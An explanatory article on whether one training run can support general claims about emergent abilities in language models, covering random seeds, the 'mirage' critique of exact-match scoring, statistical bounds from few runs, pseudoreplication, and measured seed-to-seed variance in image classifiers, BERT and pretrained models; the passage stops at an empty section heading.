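# Whether one training run can support general claims about how capabilities emerge in AI models

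## What it means to say that a capability emerged in a training run

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers say that a skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, has emerged when it appears in these models suddenly rather than gradually. Larger models may have a skill that smaller ones lack, or one model may acquire it within a short stretch of its training. Many reports of either kind rest on a single model trained once, or on a single model at each size. But training involves chance, and a second run with the same settings can end differently, which raises the question of how much one run can establish about models in general.

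### Training from scratch

A model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, which have random values at the start of training (the initialisation). Developers assemble a body of text, the corpus, cut it into sequences and feed these to the model in batches. At each position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a higher probability gives a lower loss. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, which completes one training step. A training run is the whole series of steps from random weights to finished model.

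The Pythia models, a public family from the research group EleutherAI, illustrate the scale of a training run. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), they are trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents of about 300 billion tokens. A run takes 143,000 steps, each using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens in all. The software saves 154 copies of the model per run, called checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

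The recipe is everything that specifies a training run except the seed: architecture, size, data, batch size, learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and length of training.

### What the seed fixes, and what it does not

A computer's random number generator expands one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers. In training, that stream mainly determines the initialisation and the data order, meaning the order and grouping in which training examples reach the model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew every starting weight for BERT, an older Google language model, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the tails cut off. A new seed gives new draws from the same curve. For Pythia, van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs at each of five model sizes, using new seeds but the same code, data and settings. Their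 software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changed the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Two training runs with the same seed may not produce the same model. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) seeded its software's random number generators with 42 but did not force the graphics processors to compute deterministically, so a rerun on another system could end with slightly different weights.

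After training, a different seed can affect the model's answers, because software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Higher values flatten them, and values near zero leave only the most likely token, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. At temperature 0 the sampling seed has no effect on the text, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes of its own seed, 1234. Other sources of variation remain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents attempt the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the model and setup. The spread persisted at temperature 0, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the hardware vary from run to run.

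Asking a finished model the same questions a hundred times shows how much the answers from one fixed set of weights vary, but not what a second training run would have produced. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), reports three runs of one configuration with only the training seed changed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the runs, more than the effect of any change to data or recipe that the paper tested. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the range, but an ordinary error bar, which reflects the choice of test questions, would not have shown this variation at all.

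### Emergence across scale and emergence during training

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence across scale as the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller models lack. On a graph of score against model scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' curve. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), describes this as the definition most used in academic work.

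One example in Wei and colleagues is three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on these problems until the version with 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until the version with 68 billion. Wei and colleagues did not treat such thresholds as fixed, and noted that better training data might produce an ability in a smaller model. They also describe a misleading negative result. GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

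Emergence during training concerns a single run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied it in Pythia models using prompts with one correct next token, such as a string of digits that has begun to repeat. They define the point of emergence as the earliest step at which the model assigns the correct token the highest probability. Because they could test only saved checkpoints, they estimated this point as midway between the first checkpoint that meets the definition and the one before it. The probability of the correct token stays very small, then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump that looks abrupt could have taken up to about two billion tokens of training.

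Neither kind of emergence implies the other. Models of every size might acquire a skill abruptly at different steps but all have it by the end of training, so a graph of the finished models' scores against size would show no jump. Conversely, a small model may lack a skill only because its training stopped too early. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) connects the two kinds by plotting scores at checkpoints against training loss instead of model size. On some tests, performance stays flat until the loss falls below a certain value, then rises.

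### One run per size

Each point in Wei and colleagues' scaling graphs is a separate model. Researchers who train only one model at each size still usually do so because of cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses one run per configuration in its main experiments for lack of computing power. It adds two seeds only for the 3-billion-parameter setting, which its conclusions depend on most.

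Researchers often use the same seed number for models of every size, but this does not make the initialisations comparable. A larger model has more weights, in tables of different shapes, so the same stream of random numbers fills different positions and no weight in the small model has a counterpart in the large one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the initialisations one seed produces at different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other. A laboratory can hold data order constant by giving every model identical batches in the same order, but the starting weights are still separate random draws.

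Differences between seeds can make a gradual trend look like a sudden jump on a scaling curve. Suppose a recipe produces a skill with 20% of seeds for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The probability of success rises evenly, with no threshold. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will nonetheless see a single jump from failure to success 64% of the time, and the jump is equally likely to fall between small and medium or between medium and large. Another 20% of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. The laboratory cannot tell from its one set of results whether the recipe or the choice of seeds determined where the jump appeared.

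### The objection that the score creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered an explanation that has nothing to do with seeds. Many tests give a point only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is approximately

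accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. They are not, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. In their illustration the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size, so p rises smoothly too. Raising p to the power L bends that gentle rise into a steep one. For an answer of ten tokens:

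| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When per-token accuracy rises moderately, from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely correct rises from about 11% to about 60%. Small tests exaggerate this contrast. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets roughly one answer in a thousand fully right, so a test of 100 questions will usually record a zero, as if the model had no ability at all.

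Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had catalogued on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scores: exact match with the target text, and a multiple-choice grade that counts only whether the correct option has the highest probability. They also deliberately produced a jump in small image-reconstruction networks by counting a picture as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

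One reply from critics accepts the calculation but defends the strict score. Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports Wei's argument that in a subject like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, compares the situation to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning resembles the hurdle, since one wrong step can spoil the rest. Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues note that 2724 in place of 9724 counts as a single-token error, though the answer is off by 7,000.

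The other reply is that some jumps survive a change of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports the same turning points on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, under two continuous scores, one of which is the probability of the correct option. Zhao and colleagues found that runs can still fall into two separate clusters, with and without the skill, under continuous scores. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps came from the analysis, not that real jumps are impossible. Their argument is strong when the only evidence for a jump is an exact-match score, but much weaker when a continuous score shows the same jump.

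A strict score enlarges differences due to chance as well as those due to model size. If two runs of the same recipe differ only in their random seed and reach per-token accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95, they score about 35% and 60% on a ten-token answer in which every token must be correct. Someone who saw only one of the runs would form a quite different idea of the recipe depending on which one it was.

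### Five claims of rising generality

Sellam and colleagues distinguish conclusions about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. "The skill emerged" can express either kind, and claims about procedures vary considerably in scope. The list below orders the claims by scope and numbers them for later reference.

1. **This model has the skill.** The claim concerns one set of weights. More test questions and repeated answers bear on it directly.
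2. **This recipe can produce the skill.** The success probability is above zero. Other seeds may fail, even most of them.
3. **This recipe usually produces the skill.** The success probability is high, so the claim covers seeds that nobody has run.
4. **The skill appears at a certain size or a certain step.** For size, this means that recipes below the threshold usually fail and recipes above it usually succeed. For steps, it means that runs with different seeds reach the point of emergence at about the same time.
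5. **The same holds for other corpora and tasks.** The finding carries over to models trained on other text, and to other tests of what is supposed to be the same skill. "GPT-3 could do these sums at 13 billion parameters" is a far narrower statement than "arithmetic emerges at 13 billion parameters", and LaMDA, which needed 68 billion, already contradicts the second.

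## What can be inferred from one run by statistics alone

A training run is one sample from all the runs that its recipe could have produced. What it can support depends on the claim. Other runs are irrelevant to claim 1, that this model has the skill, so the only uncertainty comes from the test.

### Testing a single model

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) treats the variance of a test score as the sum of data variance and prediction variance. Data variance arises because the test could have used a different, equally good set of questions. Prediction variance comes from the random sampling of answers.

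In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine finished models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across repetitions. None of this variation came from training, because the weights stayed the same. The variation was largest on the two smallest tests. One of these, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repetitions for tests of this size.

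Repeating a test does not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If every answer is either right or wrong, the total variance of a score is A(1 − A)/N, where A is the accuracy and N the number of questions, which here gives a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance due to sampled answers leaves a standard deviation of about 6.7 points due to the choice of questions, which only a longer test can reduce.

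Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested several models that other groups had made by training this one further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Most showed no significant gain. Open-RS1, from a project that had reported improvements of 10 to 15%, averaged 28.9% on AIME'24. DeepScaleR reached 37.0% and improved across the benchmarks. But the comparison used only the released model for each method, so the DeepScaleR result applies to one set of weights rather than to the method.

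Researchers looking for emergent skills often test one model on many tasks, which can produce false positives. If they test 200 tasks and count a skill whenever the score beats guessing at the 5% significance level, they should expect about ten apparent skills from a model that only guesses.

### From one success to a success probability

Once the test has established that the model has the skill, it follows that the recipe can produce it, which is claim 2. A recipe with zero probability of success would never have produced this model. A single failure proves much less, since even a recipe that usually works will sometimes fail.

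Claim 3, that the recipe usually produces the skill, needs a lower bound on the success probability p. Suppose researchers train k models with independently drawn seeds and all k acquire the skill. The chance of this is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a perfect record would occur just 5% of the time. Setting p^k = 0.05 and solving for p gives

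lower bound = 0.05^(1/k)

| Successes in as many runs | 95% lower bound on the success probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the counterpart of this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The same caution applies to a single successful training run, which excludes only success probabilities below 5%. The result is compatible with a recipe that fails with nine seeds out of ten and with one that never fails. After a single failure, the same algebra gives an upper bound of 95% on the success probability.

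The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have reported the run whatever its outcome. If a laboratory tries 14 seeds of a recipe that works 5% of the time, it has a 51% chance of at least one success. If it publishes only that success, the result still proves that the recipe can work, but the lower bound no longer holds.

A related calculation gives the number of seeds needed to expose an unreliable recipe. If a share f of runs fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For this chance to reach 95%, n must be at least

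ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

By the formula, a recipe that fails 30% of the time needs nine seeds (8.4 rounded up), and one that fails 10% of the time needs 29 (28.4 rounded up). Three seeds would include at least one failure about two times in three for the first recipe, but only about one time in four for the second. Carter and Woolson use the same reasoning to plan trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the trial shows with 90% confidence that the rate under that treatment is below 31%.

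### Thresholds

Claim 4 is that a skill appears at a certain model size or training step. With one model per size, each size provides a single success or failure, so the bounds for any one size are as weak as those above. The whole series can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a laboratory trains six models of increasing size, and the three smallest fail while the three largest succeed. If size made no difference, the three successes would be equally likely to fall in any of 20 combinations, only one of which puts them all at the top. The pattern would therefore have a 5% chance of arising by luck, so it is reasonable evidence that size matters. It does not locate the threshold or rule out a gradual rise like the one in the earlier example with three model sizes.

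One training run gives only one observation of the step at which a skill emerges, so it can't be used to estimate how much that step varies between seeds. The usual formula for a standard deviation divides by the number of observations minus one, which here is zero. The run is equally compatible with a recipe whose seeds all acquire the skill within a thousand steps of each other and with one whose seeds acquire it at points scattered throughout training.

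### The parts of a score

Claim 5 extends a finding to other corpora and tasks. To see what it requires, keep architecture, size and training settings fixed, and write the score from one run on one task as a sum:

score = μ + C + S + T + CS + CT + ST + CST + ε

Here μ is the average score over all the corpora, seeds and tasks that the claim covers. C, S and T are the amounts by which this corpus, this seed and this task raise or lower the score. The next four terms are interactions. CS, for example, is the effect of a seed that suits this corpus but would give no advantage on another. ε is measurement noise from the test questions and the sampled answers.

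A score of 60 might come from a mean of 60 with every other term at zero, or from a mean of 45 and a seed that added 15 points. The forecast for the next seed would be 60 in the first case and 45 in the second. The single run fits both cases exactly because it provides only one equation for nine unknown quantities.

More testing of the same model reduces ε but leaves the other eight terms unchanged. Adding tasks helps a little more, since it shows how this model's scores differ from task to task. But a model that does better at arithmetic than at analogies may do so because arithmetic is easier for all models trained this way, or because this seed happened to produce a model that is relatively good at it. Every score from the run includes the same sum μ + C + S + CS, so comparing those scores cannot separate its four terms.

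Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use a shorter version of the same idea, where a measured value equals a target value plus replicate noise. The target is the average over all replicates, such as seeds. Reliability is the share of the differences between measured items that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Li and Ni estimate it from how much K replicates of each item disagree. For N items, this comparison has N(K − 1) degrees of freedom, which is zero when K is 1.

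Two scores from one run also support each other less than they appear to, because the same chance effects influence both. Li and Ni computed two measures of how difficult each image in the CIFAR-100 dataset is for a network to learn. When both measures came from the same random seed, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. If one model shows a skill on two related tests, part of that agreement may come from the shared seed.

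Whether a factor counts as a source of error depends on how the claim is worded. Li and Ni take a rule for this from generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of measurement. Researchers should report a factor separately if the result specifies its level, and average over it if the result does not specify it and its levels are interchangeable. The claim "Arithmetic emerges at 13 billion parameters" doesn't specify a seed or a corpus, so it is about an average over both, and one run has only one of each.

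### Why checkpoints and test questions are not repetitions

A single training run can yield 154 checkpoints and answers to thousands of questions, but these are not independent repetitions of training. Treating them as if they were is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) illustrates it with a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing the brains of five males and five females gives ten data points. Weighing one male brain and one female brain five times each also gives ten, but the resulting p-value cannot show whether the sexes differ, because the sample contains only one animal of each sex. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 published animal studies and found genuine replication in only 22% and pseudoreplication in 46%. The rest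 gave too little information to judge.

Their remedy is to separate the experimental unit, which a researcher assigns independently to a condition, from the observational unit, on which measurements take place. Only experimental units count towards the sample size. In a study of how a recipe behaves across seeds, the training run is the experimental unit, while questions and checkpoints are observational units. If the average score over n questions has variance

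(variance between seeds) + (variance between questions)/n

then a larger n reduces only the second part. In the fine-tuning study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where a change of seed moved accuracy by 7.7 points, the error bar implied by a 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points. Four times as many questions would have halved the error bar and left the difference between seeds intact.

Later checkpoints also depend on earlier ones, and Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, includes dependence over time in the definition of pseudoreplication. The weights at step 100,000 are those at step 99,000 plus a thousand small changes. Both checkpoints started from the same initialisation and were trained on the same data in the same order, so an unlucky start can affect every later checkpoint.

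The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn real ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) tested this by training one GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters in each of three conditions: ordinary English, English with every sentence reversed, and English with a negation word at the start or end of each sentence, depending on whether the number of words was even or odd. The February 2026 version compares training losses with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. It reports p < 0.001 with 305 degrees of freedom for ordinary English against the negation language. A comparison of two models cannot have 305 degrees of freedom, so the test must have wrongly treated the loss values logged during each run as separate observations.

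In a later version, Wang and Ma only described their results. They wrote that one seed per condition does not allow formal statistical inference, and that confidence intervals computed within a run cannot substitute for variation between runs. They called for at least five seeds per condition. On a small corpus of simple generated sentences, the final loss was 1.96 times that of ordinary English for the negation language and 2.19 times for reversed English. On a corpus of about 100 million words, the ratios were 0.97 and 1.26, so the negation language was no longer at a disadvantage.

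Measurements within a run can support claims about that run. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, argues that the validity of repeated measurements on one mouse depends on whether the experiment aims to understand a population beyond that mouse. By the same reasoning, a thousand questions are a proper sample for a claim about one model. Checkpoints can also sharpen a comparison between two particular runs. Wang used 500 programming problems to compare two models trained from the same checkpoint. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints reduced the prediction noise and raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This is much stronger evidence that one run went better than the other, but it doesn't show that the training method behind the better run would do better again with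 new seeds.

### The case for relying on a single run

The best defence of a single run is evidence from earlier experiments that the outcome barely changes with the seed, since one run is then close to the average over seeds. Training loss is the most favourable example. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss across five seeds of a 300-million-parameter model. On Wang and Ma's small corpus, the final loss for the negation language was about 0.8 higher than for ordinary English, roughly a hundred times that standard deviation. Wang and Ma used different models and data, so their seed variation may be larger than 0.008, but it would have to be far larger to explain the gap. The ratio of 0.97 on the larger corpus has no such margin over seed variation.

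This defence works only if the earlier evidence includes several seeds of the same recipe, or a very similar one. Single runs of many different recipes are not enough. Suppose that in one world half of all recipes succeed with 98% of seeds and the other half with 2%, while in a second world every recipe succeeds with 50%. A researcher who tries 100 recipes once each will see about 50 successes in either world. But one success with a new recipe raises the chance that its next seed will succeed to 96% in the first world and leaves it at 50% in the second. The researcher can tell which world they are in only by running recipes with more than one seed.

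The evidence must also concern the same score, because some scores vary more between seeds than others. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while perplexity (a measure computed from the loss) and accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, were relatively stable. The measured effect of a change to training can also vary more on some tests than on others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a preliminary phase of training on artificial data raised the average over a set of standard tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds, so one seed would have been enough to show the gain. On a grammar test, the effect of the same phase ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so one seed could have given the wrong sign.

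A few earlier runs are rarely enough to establish that variation is small. The three seeds in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. A standard deviation is also a poor summary for a skill that a model either acquires or does not, because what matters then is how often runs fail. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row, from recipes similar enough to the new one for their results to apply to it.

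*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, proposes a way to bound the variation with less compute, using measurements from inside the run. By its standard, a single seed is enough to support a claimed gain in processing speed if the measurement covers repeated batches, but not a two-point gain in accuracy from training or any claim that a method is stable across runs.

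In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that one run can indicate how much scores would vary between runs. They trained 20 models of one billion parameters, varying the initialisation in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs. This fluctuation accounted for 82% of the differences among benchmarks in initialisation noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. A developer with one run can therefore make a good guess at which benchmarks are noisy, although discovering this relationship took repeated runs. The method is least suited to skills that models learn with some seeds but not others. A model that has failed to learn such a skill can score close to zero at every late checkpoint, which would suggest low noise even if half of the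 models trained with other seeds had learned it.

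## How much finished models differ when only the seed changes

Researchers can find out what another seed would have produced by training the same recipe with many different seeds and comparing the finished models. The best evidence that the choice of seed can be harmless comes from small image classifiers, which take so little compute that researchers can train tens of thousands of them.

### Luck on the test set

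Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the training images, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. For most of the benchmark's history, the two leading methods differed by less than one point, so a favorable seed could make one method appear better than another.

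Jordan tested whether the lucky runs had produced better networks by splitting the test images into two halves of 5,000. A better network should do well on both. After only four passes through the training data, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes, this correlation had almost disappeared. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

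Jordan's explanation is that the runs make different mistakes on borderline images. Let qᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and n the number of test images. If a run's mistake on one image has no bearing on its mistakes on the others, the variance of accuracy across runs is

variance = (1/n²) × Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

An image adds the most to the sum when half the runs get it right, and nothing when all of them get it right or all get it wrong. For one pair of test images, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test set, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149.

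The small excess over the formula can be attributed to real differences in quality, which Jordan defines as accuracy on the whole population of images that the test set samples. He proves that the variance of test scores overstates the variance of quality on average, and that subtracting the independent-errors variance corrects for this (apart from a factor of n/(n − 1), negligible here). The rounded figures give a standard deviation of quality of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, and Jordan's own estimate is 0.033. In the previous section's sum, S is therefore close to zero for this recipe and task, and nearly all the variation between runs belongs in ε. Real differences are larger after short training. After four passes, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the formula predicted 0.22, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.52 points in quality.

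It makes little difference which random choice varies, because training amplifies almost any early difference to about the same final size. When Jordan changed only the initialisation, the standard deviation after 64 passes was 0.158 points, against 0.160 when he also changed the data order and the random alterations to the images. He then changed only a single starting weight, multiplying it by 1.001. After 128 passes, the resulting network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

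Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs, but an experiment that varies one source probably captures most of the variation.

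### When the differences are real

Jordan found substantial differences in quality between runs when fine-tuning was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. After the correction for independent errors, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Runs of the larger model could differ by more than 15 points on the test set. Repeating the fine-tuning and keeping the best result is therefore useful for the larger model but has almost no benefit for the smaller one.

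The same reasoning applies to the three fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. The study's error bar of ±3.4 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7, which is the largest standard deviation that independent errors could produce. The confidence interval for the seed variation starts at 2.3 points, above that limit, so some of the models were really better than others.

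For the test with unfamiliar data, Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. The estimated standard deviation of quality was 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind, 0.257 on a set of sketches, and about 0.18 on each of two other sets of unusual images. Networks that did well on the sketches were no more likely to do well on ObjectNet, one of those other sets, so a favourable seed did not make a network generally more adaptable.

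In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found differences far larger than a quarter of a point in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

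On ordinary MNLI examples the models were nearly interchangeable, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. Jordan's formula accounts for most of that range. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples on average, so they differed in correctness on at most 6.9% on average. If a run labels example i correctly with probability qᵢ, two runs differ in correctness on that example with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The 6.9% limit therefore implies that accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points if errors on different examples are independent. A hundred draws with a standard deviation of 0.19 points typically span about 0.9 points, and the actual span was 1.2.

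McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This usually works on MNLI, but it fails on pairs like "The pilot called the nurse" and "The nurse called the pilot". The table shows accuracy across the 100 models on five constructions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

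| Construction | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

This spread probably arises because a model's reliance on the shortcut affects all the examples of a construction together. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation on a test of 1,000 examples would be at most 1.6 points, which is too small to explain the spread. Training on MNLI does little to favor either the shortcut or a proper analysis of the sentence, because both give the right label on most of its examples. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good end points, and that the starting weights and example order determine which one a run reaches.

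Whether a single run would mislead someone about the recipe depends on the construction tested. Anyone who tested one of these models on passives would have reached the right conclusion, because all 100 failed. On swapped subjects and objects, they would have concluded from one model that fine-tuned BERT ignores word order completely, and from another that it has begun to use it. McCoy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Liška and colleagues in which only a small number of 5,000 recurrent networks, an older design, passed a test of combining known operations in new ways.

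The 100 models shared their pretrained weights, so McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining too would produce even more variation. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide indirect support in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small models that read text byte by byte, and split some runs into several continuations with different data orders. By their fitted curve, models that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than fully independent runs would.

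### Benchmark scores of pretrained models

Few groups can afford to pretrain a model with billions of parameters more than once. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, using 210 billion tokens per run. They changed the initialisation between runs and kept the data order fixed.

The table gives the finished models' results on six benchmarks. The last column gives the largest standard deviation that independent errors could produce, √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is the average score and N is the number of questions.

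| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Most that independent errors could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.08% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.93% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.71% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 1,319 | 4.10% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
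| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.89% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 14,042 | 25.86% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

On five of the six benchmarks, independent errors alone could produce the spread between seeds, without any real difference in quality. A real difference is still possible, because the last column is an upper limit. MMLU is slightly above its limit, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is too imprecise for this to mean much. The models had also barely learned to do MMLU in its standard format, where guessing scores 25%, so a small spread there shows only that all the seeds fail.

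The spread between seeds matters most when a skill is just appearing. The standard deviation is about 0.2% of the average score on HellaSwag, but 13% on GSM8K and 15% on HumanEval. An average run solved about 20 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, with a standard deviation of nearly three problems. Much of this variation comes from the small numbers involved, but a researcher looking for early signs of programming ability in one model would still face the same uncertainty.

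*Physics of Language Models* reports seed effects that look larger than these, but it gives the distance between runs rather than a standard deviation. In its eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, changing the seed could move accuracy by 2 to 4 points, which matches or exceeds the gains of around 2 points that researchers often attribute to a better architecture. Large differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the initialisation varied. The highest and lowest of eight draws from a normal distribution are typically 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a range of 2 to 4 points implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, much like that of ARC-Challenge in the table.

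Averages over many tasks vary less between seeds than scores on a single test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three ordinary 3-billion-parameter runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on the standard tasks, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

*ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web pages before training, reports results for a 400-million-parameter model trained with five seeds on each of two corpora, its own and one from a competing method, UltraX. The combined benchmark score averaged 0.154 with ReScraper's corpus and 0.142 with UltraX's. The standard deviations were about 0.004, and the worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run. The paper's main results use one run per corpus. Those two runs ranked the corpora correctly but overstated the average gain by about 14%. One run per corpus was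 enough here because the gain was about three times the standard deviation between seeds.

### Different answers behind similar scores

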